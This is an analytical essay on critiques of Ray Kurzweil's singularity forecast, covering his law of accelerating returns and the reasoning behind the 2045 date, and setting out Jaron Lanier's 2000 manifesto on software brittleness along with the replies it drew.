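# Critiques of the Singularity as a Story of Accelerating Technological Change, and the Replies, from 2000 Onwards

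## What Kurzweil claimed and how the argument runs

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future period in which technology, especially machine intelligence, changes so fast and so deeply that it transforms human life irreversibly. Writers have used the word in several senses since the 1950s. The best-known version comes from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who built systems for recognising text and speech and later became a researcher at Google. Since the late 1990s he has argued that technological progress accelerates in a regular, measurable way, and that the measurements point to a singularity around 2045. From 2000 onwards, computer scientists, physicists and others disputed the measurements, the regularity and the date.

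### The word before Kurzweil

The word "singularity" came into this discussion through an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The recollection is one sentence in a long memoir and doesn't mention intelligent machines. Ulam was paraphrasing, but Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, printed the sentence as von Neumann's own words.

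The British statistician I. J. Good brought machines into the argument in 1965. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that outdid people at every intellectual activity would also design better machines than people can. Those machines would then design even better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first machine capable of starting one within the twentieth century.

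Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, applied von Neumann's word to Good's mechanism. Vinge's own list of writings, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, gives a January 1983 piece in *Omni* magazine as the first attempt in print. The influential statement came ten years later, at a NASA-sponsored symposium. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) named four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: a single computer, a large network that "wakes up", a very close link between person and machine, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge expected the event between 2005 and 2030, largely because computer hardware had improved so steadily, and kept the same dates in *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010).

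Vinge defines the singularity by the arrival of a superhuman mind. Without one, in his view, fast progress would only bring "a glut of technical riches". Kurzweil's singularity is the part of a curve of technological change that is so steep that people living through it can no longer follow what is happening. It includes superhuman machines, but the curve began long before them, which is why Kurzweil thinks one can predict the singularity's date.

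### Kurzweil's version, 1999 to 2024

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) described human life after the line between human and machine thinking has blurred. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) gave his theory its full form. It argues that every evolutionary process speeds up because each stage supplies better tools for making the next. Kurzweil applies this law to technology because he sees it as the continuation of biological evolution by other means. In his account, the singularity is change so rapid that it amounts to "a rupture in the fabric of human history".

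The 2005 book added a date for the singularity, 2045, and a long chapter of replies to critics. In it, Kurzweil also defines a "singularitarian" as anyone who understands the singularity and has thought about what it means for their own life.

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps the 2045 date but words the law more carefully. The 2001 essay had applied it to "all of technology". He now states it for information technologies, which he says get exponentially cheaper because each advance helps in designing the next. This avoids part of the objection from critics who had pointed to aeroplanes or houses, but the law then covers less of what people ordinarily mean by progress. The book also reports that, after inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, which is one doubling roughly every sixteen months. The 2005 book had given a doubling about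 every year.

### Four shapes of growth

Much of the dispute is about the shapes of curves, which small numbers can illustrate. Linear growth adds a fixed amount in each period. Exponential growth multiplies by a fixed factor, so the quantity doubles at regular intervals. In double exponential growth, the rate of growth itself grows exponentially. An S-curve, or logistic curve, starts out like an exponential and then flattens as it nears a ceiling, which is 100 in this table.

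| Period | Linear | Exponential | Double exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 16 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 16 | 256 | 14 |
| 4 | 10 | 32 | 65,536 | 25 |
| 5 | 12 | 64 | 4.3 billion | 40 |

The exponential and the S-curve are nearly identical for the first two periods, so someone with only the early data cannot tell which one they have. By period 8, the exponential has reached 512 and the S-curve 84.

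Exponential growth is also easy to underrate. *Expect exponential progress*, a 2008 opinion piece in the Christian Science Monitor, gives the example of the Human Genome Project. Halfway through its fifteen years, the project had collected only 1 percent of the genome, but the amount of data was doubling every year, and seven doublings turn 1 percent into 128 percent. Kurzweil calls the habit of projecting the current pace forward the "intuitive linear view" and blames it for most bad forecasts.

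Kurzweil's graphs nearly always have a logarithmic axis, on which 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are equally spaced. On such an axis, exponential growth is a straight line, double exponential growth bends upwards, and an S-curve flattens towards the horizontal. This lets a century of computing fit on one page. It also makes errors look smaller, since a point that is wrong by a factor of two sits barely off the line.

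### The argument in six steps

Kurzweil does not number the steps, but the argument of the essay and the 2005 book runs as follows.

1. Change has accelerated throughout history. The first cells took billions of years, the human species some hundreds of thousands, and the World Wide Web about a decade.
2. Computing has grown exponentially for a century, and faster than exponentially, through five paradigms. A paradigm here is one technical way of doing the job: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors, integrated circuits.
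3. When one paradigm nears its limit, another takes over. Each is an S-curve, and the chain of them makes a continuing exponential.
4. Computer hardware will therefore match the processing power of the human brain, and soon afterwards that of all human brains together.
5. The software of intelligence will follow, because researchers will scan the brain in ever finer detail and copy its methods.
6. Machines of that kind will improve their own design, so progress will no longer wait for human thinking, and a singularity will arrive around 2045.

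Critics challenged different steps of the argument. Step 1 relies on a chart of historical milestones, and opponents objected to the way Kurzweil chose the events. The physicist Jonathan Huebner challenged the same step by counting innovations and finding that their rate was falling. Ilkka Tuomi, a Finnish researcher, re-examined the computing data under step 2. The physicist Theodore Modis rejected step 3, arguing that the large curve is also an S-curve. Step 4 includes dates, which later events could confirm or refute. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier disputed step 5 in 2000, using software as his example, and Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed it in 2011, using the brain. Some critics expected superhuman AI themselves and doubted only that a smooth curve could lead to it or predict its date, so their objection is mainly to step 6. Critics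 who call the singularity a religion are mostly talking about the conclusion and its appeal.

Step 2 has the best numerical support. Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy in constant dollars. He had expected the points to form a straight line on a logarithmic axis, but they curved upwards. By his reckoning, this price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by about 2000. Moore's law, which describes the shrinking of transistors, covers only the fifth paradigm. Kurzweil expected that paradigm to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to replace it.

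The argument goes beyond the data at step 3. The usual objection to any exponential is that resources run out, as they do for rabbits in a new habitat. Kurzweil answers that an evolutionary process draws on its own accumulated order and the variety of its surroundings, and that neither will run short this century. Four past shifts between paradigms support the expectation of a fifth, but all four come from one industry, and the essay gives no reason why a successor must be ready on time.

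### The mathematics of the law

The law also has a mathematical form, which *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, sets out in a few lines. Let V be the computing power that a unit of money buys, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t time. The model assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

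V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V, so W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t)

Better computers help people design better computers, and the result is ordinary exponential growth. For the second level of growth the appendix brings in the money spent on computing, N, which also rises exponentially as computers become more useful:

N = c₃e^(c₄t) and dW/dt = c₂NV, so W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)]

Double exponential growth has an exponential inside the exponent, as in the appendix's correct solution. The 2001 essay got this wrong. Its final formula raises an exponential in t to a further power of t, which gives t² in the exponent. The result grows faster than an exponential, but its growth rate rises only linearly.

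The algebra is sound, but the result depends on the assumption that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. If discoveries get harder, so that the rate grows only with the square root of computing power, the same model with steady spending gives growth like t² rather than exponential growth. If the rate instead grows with the square of existing knowledge, W becomes infinite at a definite date. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* works through this last case but rejects it because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. Kurzweil considers proportionality conservative, because independent inventions multiply each other's effects. Whether discoveries do get harder is an empirical question that the model cannot settle.

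Kurzweil now describes "singularity" as a metaphor for a change that people cannot grasp with their present intelligence, whereas mathematicians use the word for a point where a quantity goes to infinity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, explains the name by the point where a function breaks down and says the law of accelerating returns is supposed to prove the event inevitable. That is a fair account of where the word comes from, but exponential and double exponential curves are finite on every date. They have no special point that marks a singularity, so its date has to be based on something other than the shape of the curve.

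### Twenty thousand years of progress in a century

Kurzweil's most repeated slogan is that the twenty-first century will bring some 20,000 years of progress "at today's rate". Kurzweil (2002) made a milder claim in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, saying that the next thirty years would be like 140 years at the current rate. Kapor, a software entrepreneur, had bet that no computer would pass for human in conversation by 2029. The reply does not show how Kurzweil calculated the 140 years, but the calculation is easy to reconstruct.

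If the rate of progress in 2000 is one year of progress per calendar year and doubles every decade, it reaches 2 after the first decade, 4 after the second and 8 after the third. Counting each decade in full at its closing rate gives 10 × (2 + 4 + 8) = 140 years of progress in the first thirty years. Over the full century there are ten such terms, the last of them 10 × 1,024, and they add up to 20,460 years of progress.

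This count is too high, because the rate reaches 2 only at the end of the first decade. Counting each decade at its opening rate gives a total that is too low. If the rate rises continuously, the total over T years is the integral of 2^(t/10), which equals (10/ln 2) × (2^(T/10) − 1).

| Calendar years | Opening rate | Continuous rise | Closing rate | Kurzweil's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | 67 | 100 | a century |
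| 30 | 70 | 101 | 140 | 140 |
| 100 | 10,230 | 14,800 | 20,460 | about 20,000 |

All of Kurzweil's figures match a calculation that counts each decade at its closing rate. If the rate grows continuously, the total is about 28 percent lower, which matters little because the slogan is only an order-of-magnitude claim. Half of the progress falls in the last decade. Kurzweil (2005) gave the same split in *Kurzweil's Law*, a talk for the Long Now Foundation, where he predicted 10,000 years' worth of change in the next ninety years and 20,000 in the next hundred.

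The figures for the past are less consistent. If each decade is counted at its closing rate, the twentieth century comes to 10 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), or about 20 years at the rate of 2000, and going further back never takes the sum above 20. The 2005 book gives 20, but the 2001 essay gives 25 for the same century, and the reply to Kapor gives 30 for the past 140 years. The higher figures are possible only if the rate doubled more slowly in the past. Kurzweil believes it did, because he thinks the acceleration is itself accelerating. In that case, a fixed ten-year doubling is a simplification for both the past and the future.

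In another of the book's examples, Kurzweil writes that after 2000 the world will make twenty years of progress in fourteen calendar years and then another twenty in seven. The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, assumes that this pattern continues and finds that the reasoning "quickly veers into the absurd". If each twenty-year block of progress took half as long as the one before, 14 + 7 + 3.5 and so on would never pass 28 years, and progress would become infinite by 2028. The example invites that reading, but the model behind it, in which the rate of progress doubles every ten years, does not have this fault. It gives blocks of about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, which keep shrinking but have no finite total.

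The total depends far more on the assumed doubling time than on the method of adding up. If the rate of progress doubles every fifteen years instead of ten, the continuous total for the century falls from 14,800 to about 2,200 years, and if it doubles every twenty, the total is about 900. Nobody has a way to measure which doubling time is right. The slogan's main difficulty is that every version of the sum assumes progress is a single quantity on a single scale. Kurzweil measures it by the "paradigm-shift rate", the frequency of fundamental changes in technical approach, so someone first has to decide what counts as a fundamental change and whether the printing press and the web browser count equally.

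Michael Dertouzos, of the MIT Laboratory for Computer Science, made a related point in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* (Kurzweil, 2001). He granted that transistors multiply, but said that people use them, "and that's where exponential change stops". Word processors, he argued, have not produced better writing than Lao Tzu's. A commenter under *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, on the discussion site LessWrong, listed technologies that had not improved exponentially, among them nuclear power, transport, crop yields and the cost of construction. Kurzweil can answer that computing will accelerate progress in other fields once they become matters of information, but that is a forecast, and his figure of 20,000 years of progress already assumes it.

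### Where the year 2045 comes from

The date comes from three estimates: what a brain can compute, what $1,000 will buy, and how much money the world spends on computers.

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing capacity by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In the 2005 book, he uses 10¹⁶ for a machine that reproduces the function of each brain region, and allows 10¹⁹ for one that imitates every neuron in detail. At 10¹⁶ per person, the total for a human race of ten billion is 10²⁶.

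For the machines, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* fits a double exponential to the twentieth-century data:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × (20.4/6)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The formula gives 10⁻⁵ for 1900 and about 2.5 billion for 2000. By the formula, $1,000 would buy computing power equal to one human brain around 2023 and to the whole human race around 2049. Large errors in the estimate of the brain's computing power change these dates little. If the right figure is 10¹⁹, a thousand times higher, the first date moves from 2023 to about 2031. Kurzweil made this point in reply to critics of the brain estimate, and it holds as long as the growth continues.

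AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a page by a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs the rest of the argument from scattered passages of the book. Kurzweil predicts that in the early 2030s $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second. The world will by then spend about $10¹² a year on computing, a billion times as much, so each year's new machines will add at least 10²⁶ calculations per second, which equals the capacity of all human brains. Kurzweil does not call this the singularity, because the expansion of intelligence is not yet profound enough. He places the singularity in the mid-2040s, when $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second and a year's spending will buy 10³⁵, making each year's new hardware a billion times as powerful as all human brains today.

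AI Impacts could find no reason for setting the threshold at a billion times human intelligence, or for thinking that matching all of humanity every year would not profoundly disrupt the world. The choice of threshold changes the date considerably. With spending held at a trillion dollars, the appendix's formula puts new hardware level with the human race in about 2026, a million times greater in about 2042 and a billion times greater in about 2049. Any of these years could have been chosen as the date of the Singularity. Kurzweil's 2045 is not among them, though it is close enough to 2049 for an argument in round numbers.

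AI Impacts also found smaller gaps in the calculation, which compares the computers the world makes in a year with all the brains alive, when it should count all the computers in use. That changes little if machines last a few years. The treatment of software is a more serious problem. Kurzweil says that hardware is necessary but not sufficient, and he expects models of the brain good enough for human-level machines by 2029, because brain scanning improves exponentially. But the arithmetic behind 2045 has no term for software, and the book never compares the growth of understanding, in years, with the growth of hardware, so it gives no grounds for saying that the software will be ready when the machines are.

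## Jaron Lanier against Kurzweil, 2000 to 2001

One of the first widely read attacks on the singularity was mainly about software, which Kurzweil's arithmetic for 2045 leaves out. The American computer scientist Jaron Lanier published *One Half a Manifesto* (Lanier, 2000), better known as *One Half of a Manifesto*, on Edge, a website where scientists and writers comment on each other's essays. Edge's *archive 2000* (2000) dates the essay 11 November, but Eugene Leitl had already copied the whole text to a mailing list on 29 September, under the heading *Lanier's losing his edge?* (Leitl, 2000). *Wired* magazine ran a version in December with the subtitle "Why stupid software will save the future from neo-Darwinian machines", as recorded in Emergent Epistemology Salon's *Cybernetic Totalism* (2008).

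Lanier was an insider. According to Cave's *Artificial Stupidity*, he entered college at fifteen and coined the term "virtual reality" before he was twenty-five. He founded VPL, which Harvey Blume, reviewing the essay in The American Prospect, calls the first business to try to build virtual reality. By 2000 he was lead scientist of the National Tele-Immersion Initiative, a project to let people in different places meet in one simulated room over the Internet. He called the essay half a manifesto because a full one would also have praised the computer culture growing outside the technological elite.

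### Six beliefs, one of them a forecast

Lanier aimed at more than Kurzweil. He attacked a set of ideas that he thought technologists had stopped questioning, and he named the set cybernetic totalism. Cybernetics, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s, is the study of feedback and control in machines and living things. Lanier admires it as a metaphor and objects to people who treat it as the only metaphor. His "partial roster" of their beliefs runs, in shortened form:

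1. Patterns of information are the ultimate and best way to understand reality.
2. People are no more than such patterns.
3. Subjective experience does not exist, or is a side effect that doesn't matter.
4. Darwin's theory, or something like it, is the best description of all creativity and culture.
5. Moore's law will improve the quality of information systems as well as their quantity.
6. Biology and physics will merge with computer science, and around 2020 computers will change the world so much that human life becomes either impossible or unrecognisable.

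Only the sixth belief is a dated forecast. Lanier calls it an eschatology, a doctrine of the end of history, and associates it with Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler. It seems to him to follow from a worldview that the biologist Richard Dawkins and the philosopher Daniel Dennett have expressed most sharply. Yet he can't imagine either of them worrying about nanorobots taking over the planet, and he wonders whether they see a flaw in the logic. He suggests the flaw is that the forecasters have confused ideal computers with real ones. He asks readers to judge that point separately from his "admittedly provocative" views on the other five beliefs.

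The request is reasonable. The first four beliefs are mostly philosophical and have little bearing on dates. Someone who thinks a mind is a pattern of information can still expect programmers to need centuries to write one. Someone who denies that a machine will ever have experiences can still expect it to design better machines than people do, which is all that Good's intelligence explosion requires. The forecast depends mainly on the fifth belief, that better hardware brings better software, and evidence can count for or against it.

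Two of the replies support this. Dennett, whom Lanier treats as a chief source of the philosophy, did not accept the whole forecast. *Re: Jaron Lanier Got Up My Shnoz on AI* (Du Pasquier, 2002) reports that Dennett's answer on Edge dismissed the hope of soon reaching physical immortality through cell repair as a foolish fantasy that underestimates the complexity of life. In *Re: Lanier's losing his edge?* (2000), Dan Fabulich agreed with most of the six beliefs but thought the fifth was false at the time and would become true only when computers held minds equal to human ones. Faster hardware would then mean more and quicker thinkers working on further improvements, and the sixth would follow. Fabulich added that raising the quality of intelligence might turn out to be fundamentally hard, in which case no singularity would come soon. The whole forecast then depends on the first human-level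 program, and Lanier's objection is that somebody has to write that program.

### Why faster machines did not bring better programs

Lanier accepts the hardware trend. If computing speed for a given price doubles every year and a half, it doubles twenty times in thirty years, a millionfold improvement, and he expected a machine that fast to be a cheap consumer product. But programs had not kept up, which he calls the "Great Shame" of computer science. He proposes, half in jest, a reverse Moore's law, under which software becomes larger and slower until it uses up whatever the new hardware provides. He admits this is "not being entirely fair", since speech recognition and translation had improved.

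Lanier's example is a program that indexes files so that a user can search them by content. Around 1990, the program took about an hour to index the files on his laptop. Ten years later he had a far faster laptop with far more storage, but the job ran overnight.

One cause is mathematical, since for many tasks doubling the data more than doubles the work. A machine whose speed doubles every eighteen months becomes about 100 times faster in ten years. If the amount of data also grows 100-fold, a task of this kind that used to take an hour will take longer than an hour on the faster machine.

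| Work for n items grows like | Increase in work | Time on the new machine |
|---|---|---|
| n | 100 times | 1 hour |
| n log n (starting from a million items) | 133 times | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| n^1.5 | 1,000 times | 10 hours |
| n² | 10,000 times | 100 hours |

In harder problems, each added item doubles the work, as when a program tries every possible combination. A machine twice as fast can then handle only one more item, so exponential progress in hardware gives only linear progress in what people can do with it. If designing better computers poses problems of this kind, knowledge does not grow in proportion to computing power, as Kurzweil's model assumes it does.

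The laptop is a poor example of it, though, because building an index takes work close to n log n, which would have added only minutes. Lanier's second cause, that hard disks grew faster than the connections to them, explains the case better. If a disk holds 1,000 times as much and the connection is 100 times as fast, reading the whole disk takes ten times as long, so a job that took an hour now takes all night. Lanier compares this to a badly designed road system, where one narrow stretch holds up all the traffic.

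His third cause is brittleness. Software "breaks before it bends", because a small mistake can stop a whole program. Changing code is therefore risky, so programmers build on top of old code instead of replacing it. As a program grows, it accumulates more of this legacy code, and programmers spend more effort on small incompatibilities between parts written by different people for different purposes. They could spare their successors some of this work by planning ahead, but that takes time, and companies rush out new versions to keep up with hardware. On this account, Moore's law makes software possible but also lowers its quality.

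Lanier later explained brittleness in terms of evolution. In a 2006 restatement that appears in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, he observes that all people have different genes but few have serious birth defects. He argues that small genetic changes usually have small effects, which natural selection can act on, while small changes to a program too often cause a crash, from which nothing can be learned. Eric Raymond, a programmer and open-source advocate, called this a howler in Cato Unbound's *Reply to Lanier* (2006). He pointed out that a single mutation in the genes that lay out a fruit fly's body can have drastic effects, and that both DNA and digital media rely on error correction that can fail.

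Raymond is right that biology has its own brittle parts. But error correction protects a stored program from accidental damage, and Lanier was describing the effects of deliberate changes to it. A perfectly stored file can still contain a change that crashes the system. Lanier's argument also requires only that most mutations aren't drastic, which one drastic mutation in a fly doesn't disprove.

Lanier asks whether software behaves this way because people write it badly or because of something in the nature of software. He calls this the most important question about humanity's future, if Kurzweil's scenario has any credibility at all. He has no proof that the difficulty is intrinsic, only what he calls "metaphorical support" from evolution. Evolution also builds in layers, and in every example he knows, a layer that can change fast cannot change very much. Germs, for example, soon adapt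 to a new drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. He uses this pattern to argue against a hope among his colleagues that a neural network running on an ordinary operating system might grow until it had a flash of insight and rewrote the system underneath it.

### Helpdesks, immortality and predestination

Lanier argued that if hardware kept improving and software stayed mediocre, the result would be "a planet of helpdesks". After another twenty or thirty years of Moore's law, there would be so much computation on Earth that almost everyone would be occupied with keeping it running. He had joked elsewhere that this would achieve the socialist dream of full employment by capitalist means. As a forecast for 2020 to 2030, it has failed so far, since most people in 2026 still do other kinds of work.

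Lanier expected genetic engineering and nanotechnology to run into the software problem too, because someone has to design and check every modification. Good software would make near-immortality cheap, while bad software would make it expensive, so that perhaps only the rich would get it. He feared that by the middle of the century the very rich and everyone else might no longer seem to belong to one species. But bad software would also protect humanity by making designer plagues and runaway machines hard to build. Kurzweil answered that technologies with exponentially improving price-performance soon become almost free, and pointed to the information on the web. His answer addresses the cost of computing, but Lanier was worried about the cost of getting complicated designs right, which need not fall as computing gets cheaper.

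The essay ends with politics, where Lanier argues that Marxism's greatest crime was claiming to be the only complete path to understanding life, more than the fact that much of it was false. Orthodox Marxists also held that history moves through fixed stages to a known end, and Lanier finds the same "doctrine of historical predestination" in the singularity. He thinks the new doctrine could spread further than the old one because its believers write the software that other people have to use. He sees no difference between "machine autonomy and the abdication of human responsibility". Whatever happens will result from what particular people do, and a theory in which technology advances by itself excuses them from responsibility.

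The comparison with Marxism cannot show that Kurzweil's forecast is false, since a doctrine may have bad political effects and still be correct about the future. Unlike Marxism, the movement also has no party or state. Blume suggested that Dennett may be the nearest thing it has to a Marx, but noted that it has no Lenin. He still thought the warning against all-embracing theories was the most valuable part of Lanier's essay, and complained that respondents skipped it to argue about practical matters.

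In his reply, Kurzweil writes that the story of the century "has not yet been written", that no particular outcome is inevitable, and that technology amplifies both people's creative and destructive sides. He treats only evolution's continued exponential pace as settled. On this view, people may choose what to do with technology but not how fast it comes, and that speed is a large part of what Lanier wanted someone to answer for.

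### Reactions in the autumn of 2000

Thirteen people commented on Edge, including the physicists Freeman Dyson, Lee Smolin and Philip Anderson and the writers Bruce Sterling and Kevin Kelly. In *cybernetic totalism, creative error and Sirens' voices* (McCarty, 2000), Willard McCarty sent long extracts to a mailing list for humanities scholars.

George Dyson, a historian of technology, agreed that most code is lousy but drew the opposite conclusion. In 1956 von Neumann had published a paper on how to build reliable organisms from unreliable components, and Dyson thought it made no difference whether the unreliable part was the hardware or the code. He believed the soup of old subroutines and crashing operating systems was pushing computing towards the fault-tolerant methods of molecular biology, and so bringing the digital world to life. But in von Neumann's method, many parts do the same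 job and the majority outvotes the ones that fail. This works when parts fail independently. Copies of one program all contain the same mistake, so a vote among them can't correct it.

Dennett compared the essay with *Computer Power and Human Reason*, the 1976 book in which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum turned against the ambitions of his own field. He found the same tension in both, between calling the totalists' dream impossible and calling it dangerous because they might succeed. Dennett's most charitable reading combined the two: the totalists are wrong, but people who take them seriously may build something else that is evil. He warned Lanier that readers who hated technology without understanding it would love the message, and that "they are not your friends". Du Pasquier quotes a blunter line from the same answer: "Grow up and do some real criticism, worth responding to."

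The roboticist Rodney Brooks called Lanier "a closet Searlean", after the philosopher John Searle, who argued that a computer could follow rules for answering questions in Chinese without understanding the language. Brooks's gibe fits Lanier's remarks on consciousness, in which he admits that his refusal to grant computers moral standing ultimately rests on faith. It doesn't apply to his argument about software, which doesn't depend on whether computers are conscious.

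Members of the extropian mailing list, who hoped that technology would greatly extend human life and abilities, recognised themselves in the essay. Fehlinger (2000), in *A harrumph at the Singularity*, told the list that cybernetic totalism was Lanier's name for what people there called "Singularitarian thinking". Alambar (2000), in *Cybernetic Totalism?*, called the essay a "hit piece" and asked whether anyone was preparing a rebuttal. Leitl found several non sequiturs in it but called Lanier "not stupid". An editor at the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, gave an admittedly uncharitable summary in *Jaron Lanier Takes On "Cybernetic Totalists"*: "I am right and virtuous, and you are all evil and deluded."

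Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher, gave the most useful answer from that side. Sandberg (2000), in *Re: "Cybernetic Totalism?"*, conceded that much writing about the technological future was badly thought out, including some of his own. But he thought Lanier's argument about software would apply to all engineering. All engineers use imperfect tools and make mistakes, and they deal with them through failsafes, redundancy and quality checks. By Lanier's reasoning, every design should end up as a certified pile of safety measures that doesn't work, yet bridges and aircraft plainly do work. Lanier could reply that safety measures are expensive, since he says himself that complex software can approach reliability "only at great expense". They would then disagree about how fast the expense grows with the size of the system, and neither side had figures.

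Moss (2000), in *Re: "Cybernetic Totalism?"*, found the essay "very confused" but took a serious argument from it. The argument is that a fully autonomous machine is of no use to anybody, any more than a factory that makes only self-driving cars that carry no passengers. If such AI is neither good science nor useful technology, people must want it for some other reason, which looks religious. Sandberg (2000), in a second post under the same heading, agreed that there was probably a spiritual drive to be an agent of evolution. He added that software agents and smart houses could be very useful without being wholly autonomous, and that Lanier was also attacking the much wider idea that something big was about to happen.

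### The postscript on Kurzweil

While Lanier was writing his answers to the Edge comments, he and Kurzweil spoke one after the other at an event in Atlanta, where Kurzweil showed many slides of exponential curves. Lanier responded in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (Lanier, 2000), where he turned from software to the curves and asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck by choosing points that fit the curves he wants to find".

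Lanier shows how easily this happens by drawing a pessimist's curve, which starts with Sputnik, continues through Apollo and the space shuttle, and ends with the then-recent failures of Mars missions. The curve slopes downwards, and extending it seems to prove that space exploration will wind down. Lanier had heard opponents of NASA's budget argue this way. He thought the extrapolation was meaningless and said that Kurzweil's optimistic ones were essentially similar. Reusable rockets have since multiplied the number of launches, so the pessimist's curve would have misled people.

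Lanier also argues that a real trend can stop, and gives the size of dinosaurs as an example. Dinosaurs grew larger in a kind of arms race, probably faster than linearly. A "Kurzweilosaurus", he writes, might have calculated that its descendants would soon be able to touch the moon on tiptoe, and not long afterwards be as big as the universe. The race ended, perhaps because of an object from space, and was followed by other kinds of competition rather than another race for size. Lanier sees the history of life as many local, bounded exponentials like this one, while Kurzweil sees them all converging "like a coherent laser" on a date within the lifetime of his audience.

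Lanier's third case is a 1966 forecast in *Time* magazine that by 2000 machines would do all the work and every American would receive a comfortable income, about $30,000 to $40,000 in 1966 dollars. The underlying trends continued, and by most measures both technology and productivity grew exponentially, but people kept working. Lanier suggests several reasons: the public rejected nuclear power, the country had locked itself into cars and freeways, population grew, wealth became more unequal, and the work ethic persisted in law and habit. Some of these opposing forces also grow exponentially. In India, for example, population growth absorbed the gains from high-yield farming.

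Lanier's last case is personal. He was nine in 1969, and remembers the sixties as a time when moral progress seemed to be heading for a singularity of its own. His list of milestones runs from 1776 through the Civil War, women's suffrage and civil rights to the anti-war movement, women's liberation, gay rights and animal rights. He gives few dates. If the Civil War is dated to 1861, women's suffrage to the American vote in 1920, civil rights to the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955, and the anti-war movement to the first large marches against the Vietnam War in 1965, the gaps are 85, 59, 35 and 10 years. They shrink as the gaps on Kurzweil's slides do, but this pattern depends on which dates are chosen. If women's suffrage is dated to the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 instead, it comes before the Civil War and the gaps no longer shrink steadily.

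Lanier does not deny that exponential processes exist, and he wants to believe that moral progress is one that lasts. He says the hard part is knowing when a process will outrun its surroundings for a while, as the Internet had, and when they will catch up.

### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil answered both pieces in July 2001, in *One Half of an Argument* (Kurzweil, 2001). He praises Lanier's work on virtual reality and agrees that consciousness matters and that science cannot measure it. But he says Lanier shows "engineer's pessimism", which means being too absorbed in current difficulties to see where one's own field is going. His example is the Internet in the mid-1980s, when it had tens of thousands of nodes. The number was doubling every year, but engineers could add only a few thousand a year at the time, so hardly anyone expected tens of millions within a decade.

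Kurzweil defends his choice of points by saying that the more data he adds to his dozens of graphs, the clearer the trends become. He asks whether Lanier imagines that some calculator from 1901 has better price-performance than a computer from 2001. He says additional machines simply fill in the chain of S-curves.

This is a good answer for computing, because no selection of calculating machines would make the century's progress disappear. But it doesn't settle which curves belong on the slides. Kurzweil chose computing after it had become the fastest-improving technology in history. A fair test would list technologies before anyone knew how much they would improve, then count how many improved exponentially and for how long. Adding points to the computing graph can't provide that count, and Kurzweil doesn't address the space example in his reply.

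Kurzweil does answer the dinosaur comparison. He argues that a bigger body may or may not help an animal, since a smaller one may be more agile, but better price-performance is always an advantage. The pressure for better computers therefore never lets up, while the pressure for larger animals can. This explains why people keep trying to improve computers, but not why they would keep succeeding. Cheaper housing would just as clearly be an advantage, and builders have not made it exponentially cheaper.

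Kurzweil dismisses the *Time* forecast in one sentence, saying that one wrong prediction in 1966 does not discredit all discussion of trends. That is true, but he overlooks that the trend in productivity held while the conclusion about society proved wrong. In the same way, computing could follow Kurzweil's graph exactly without bringing the changes in human life that he expects from it.

Kurzweil disputes Lanier's facts about software. He says anyone who thinks old programs were better should try to do a day's work on a fifteen-year-old computer. In his view, delays persist because users keep asking for more functions, and would vanish if they stopped. He also argues that complex software need not be brittle, since programs land aircraft and monitor intensive-care patients with very few failures. These are fair examples of reliable software, but they are also examples of the great expense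 that Lanier had mentioned.

Kurzweil's reply compares speech-recognition software from 1985, which cost $5,000 and had a vocabulary of 1,000 words, with a far more accurate program from 2001, which cost $50 and had a vocabulary of 100,000 words. That is a 10,000-fold gain in words per dollar in sixteen years. He also says that three or four of his programmers could do in a few months what a dozen or more had needed a year or more to do twenty-five years before, and he estimates that software productivity doubles about every six years. If "a few months" means three or four, his comparison gives a gain of between 9 and 16 times, or a doubling every six to eight years, which is consistent with his estimate.

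The two figures measure different things. If programmer productivity doubles every six years, it grows only a little more than sixfold in sixteen years, the period in which speech recognition improved 10,000-fold. Most of that improvement must therefore have come from faster hardware, a mass market and better methods, and little from programmers getting more done. The six-year estimate also rests on one man's experience of his own teams, whereas the hardware curve was based on 49 machines.

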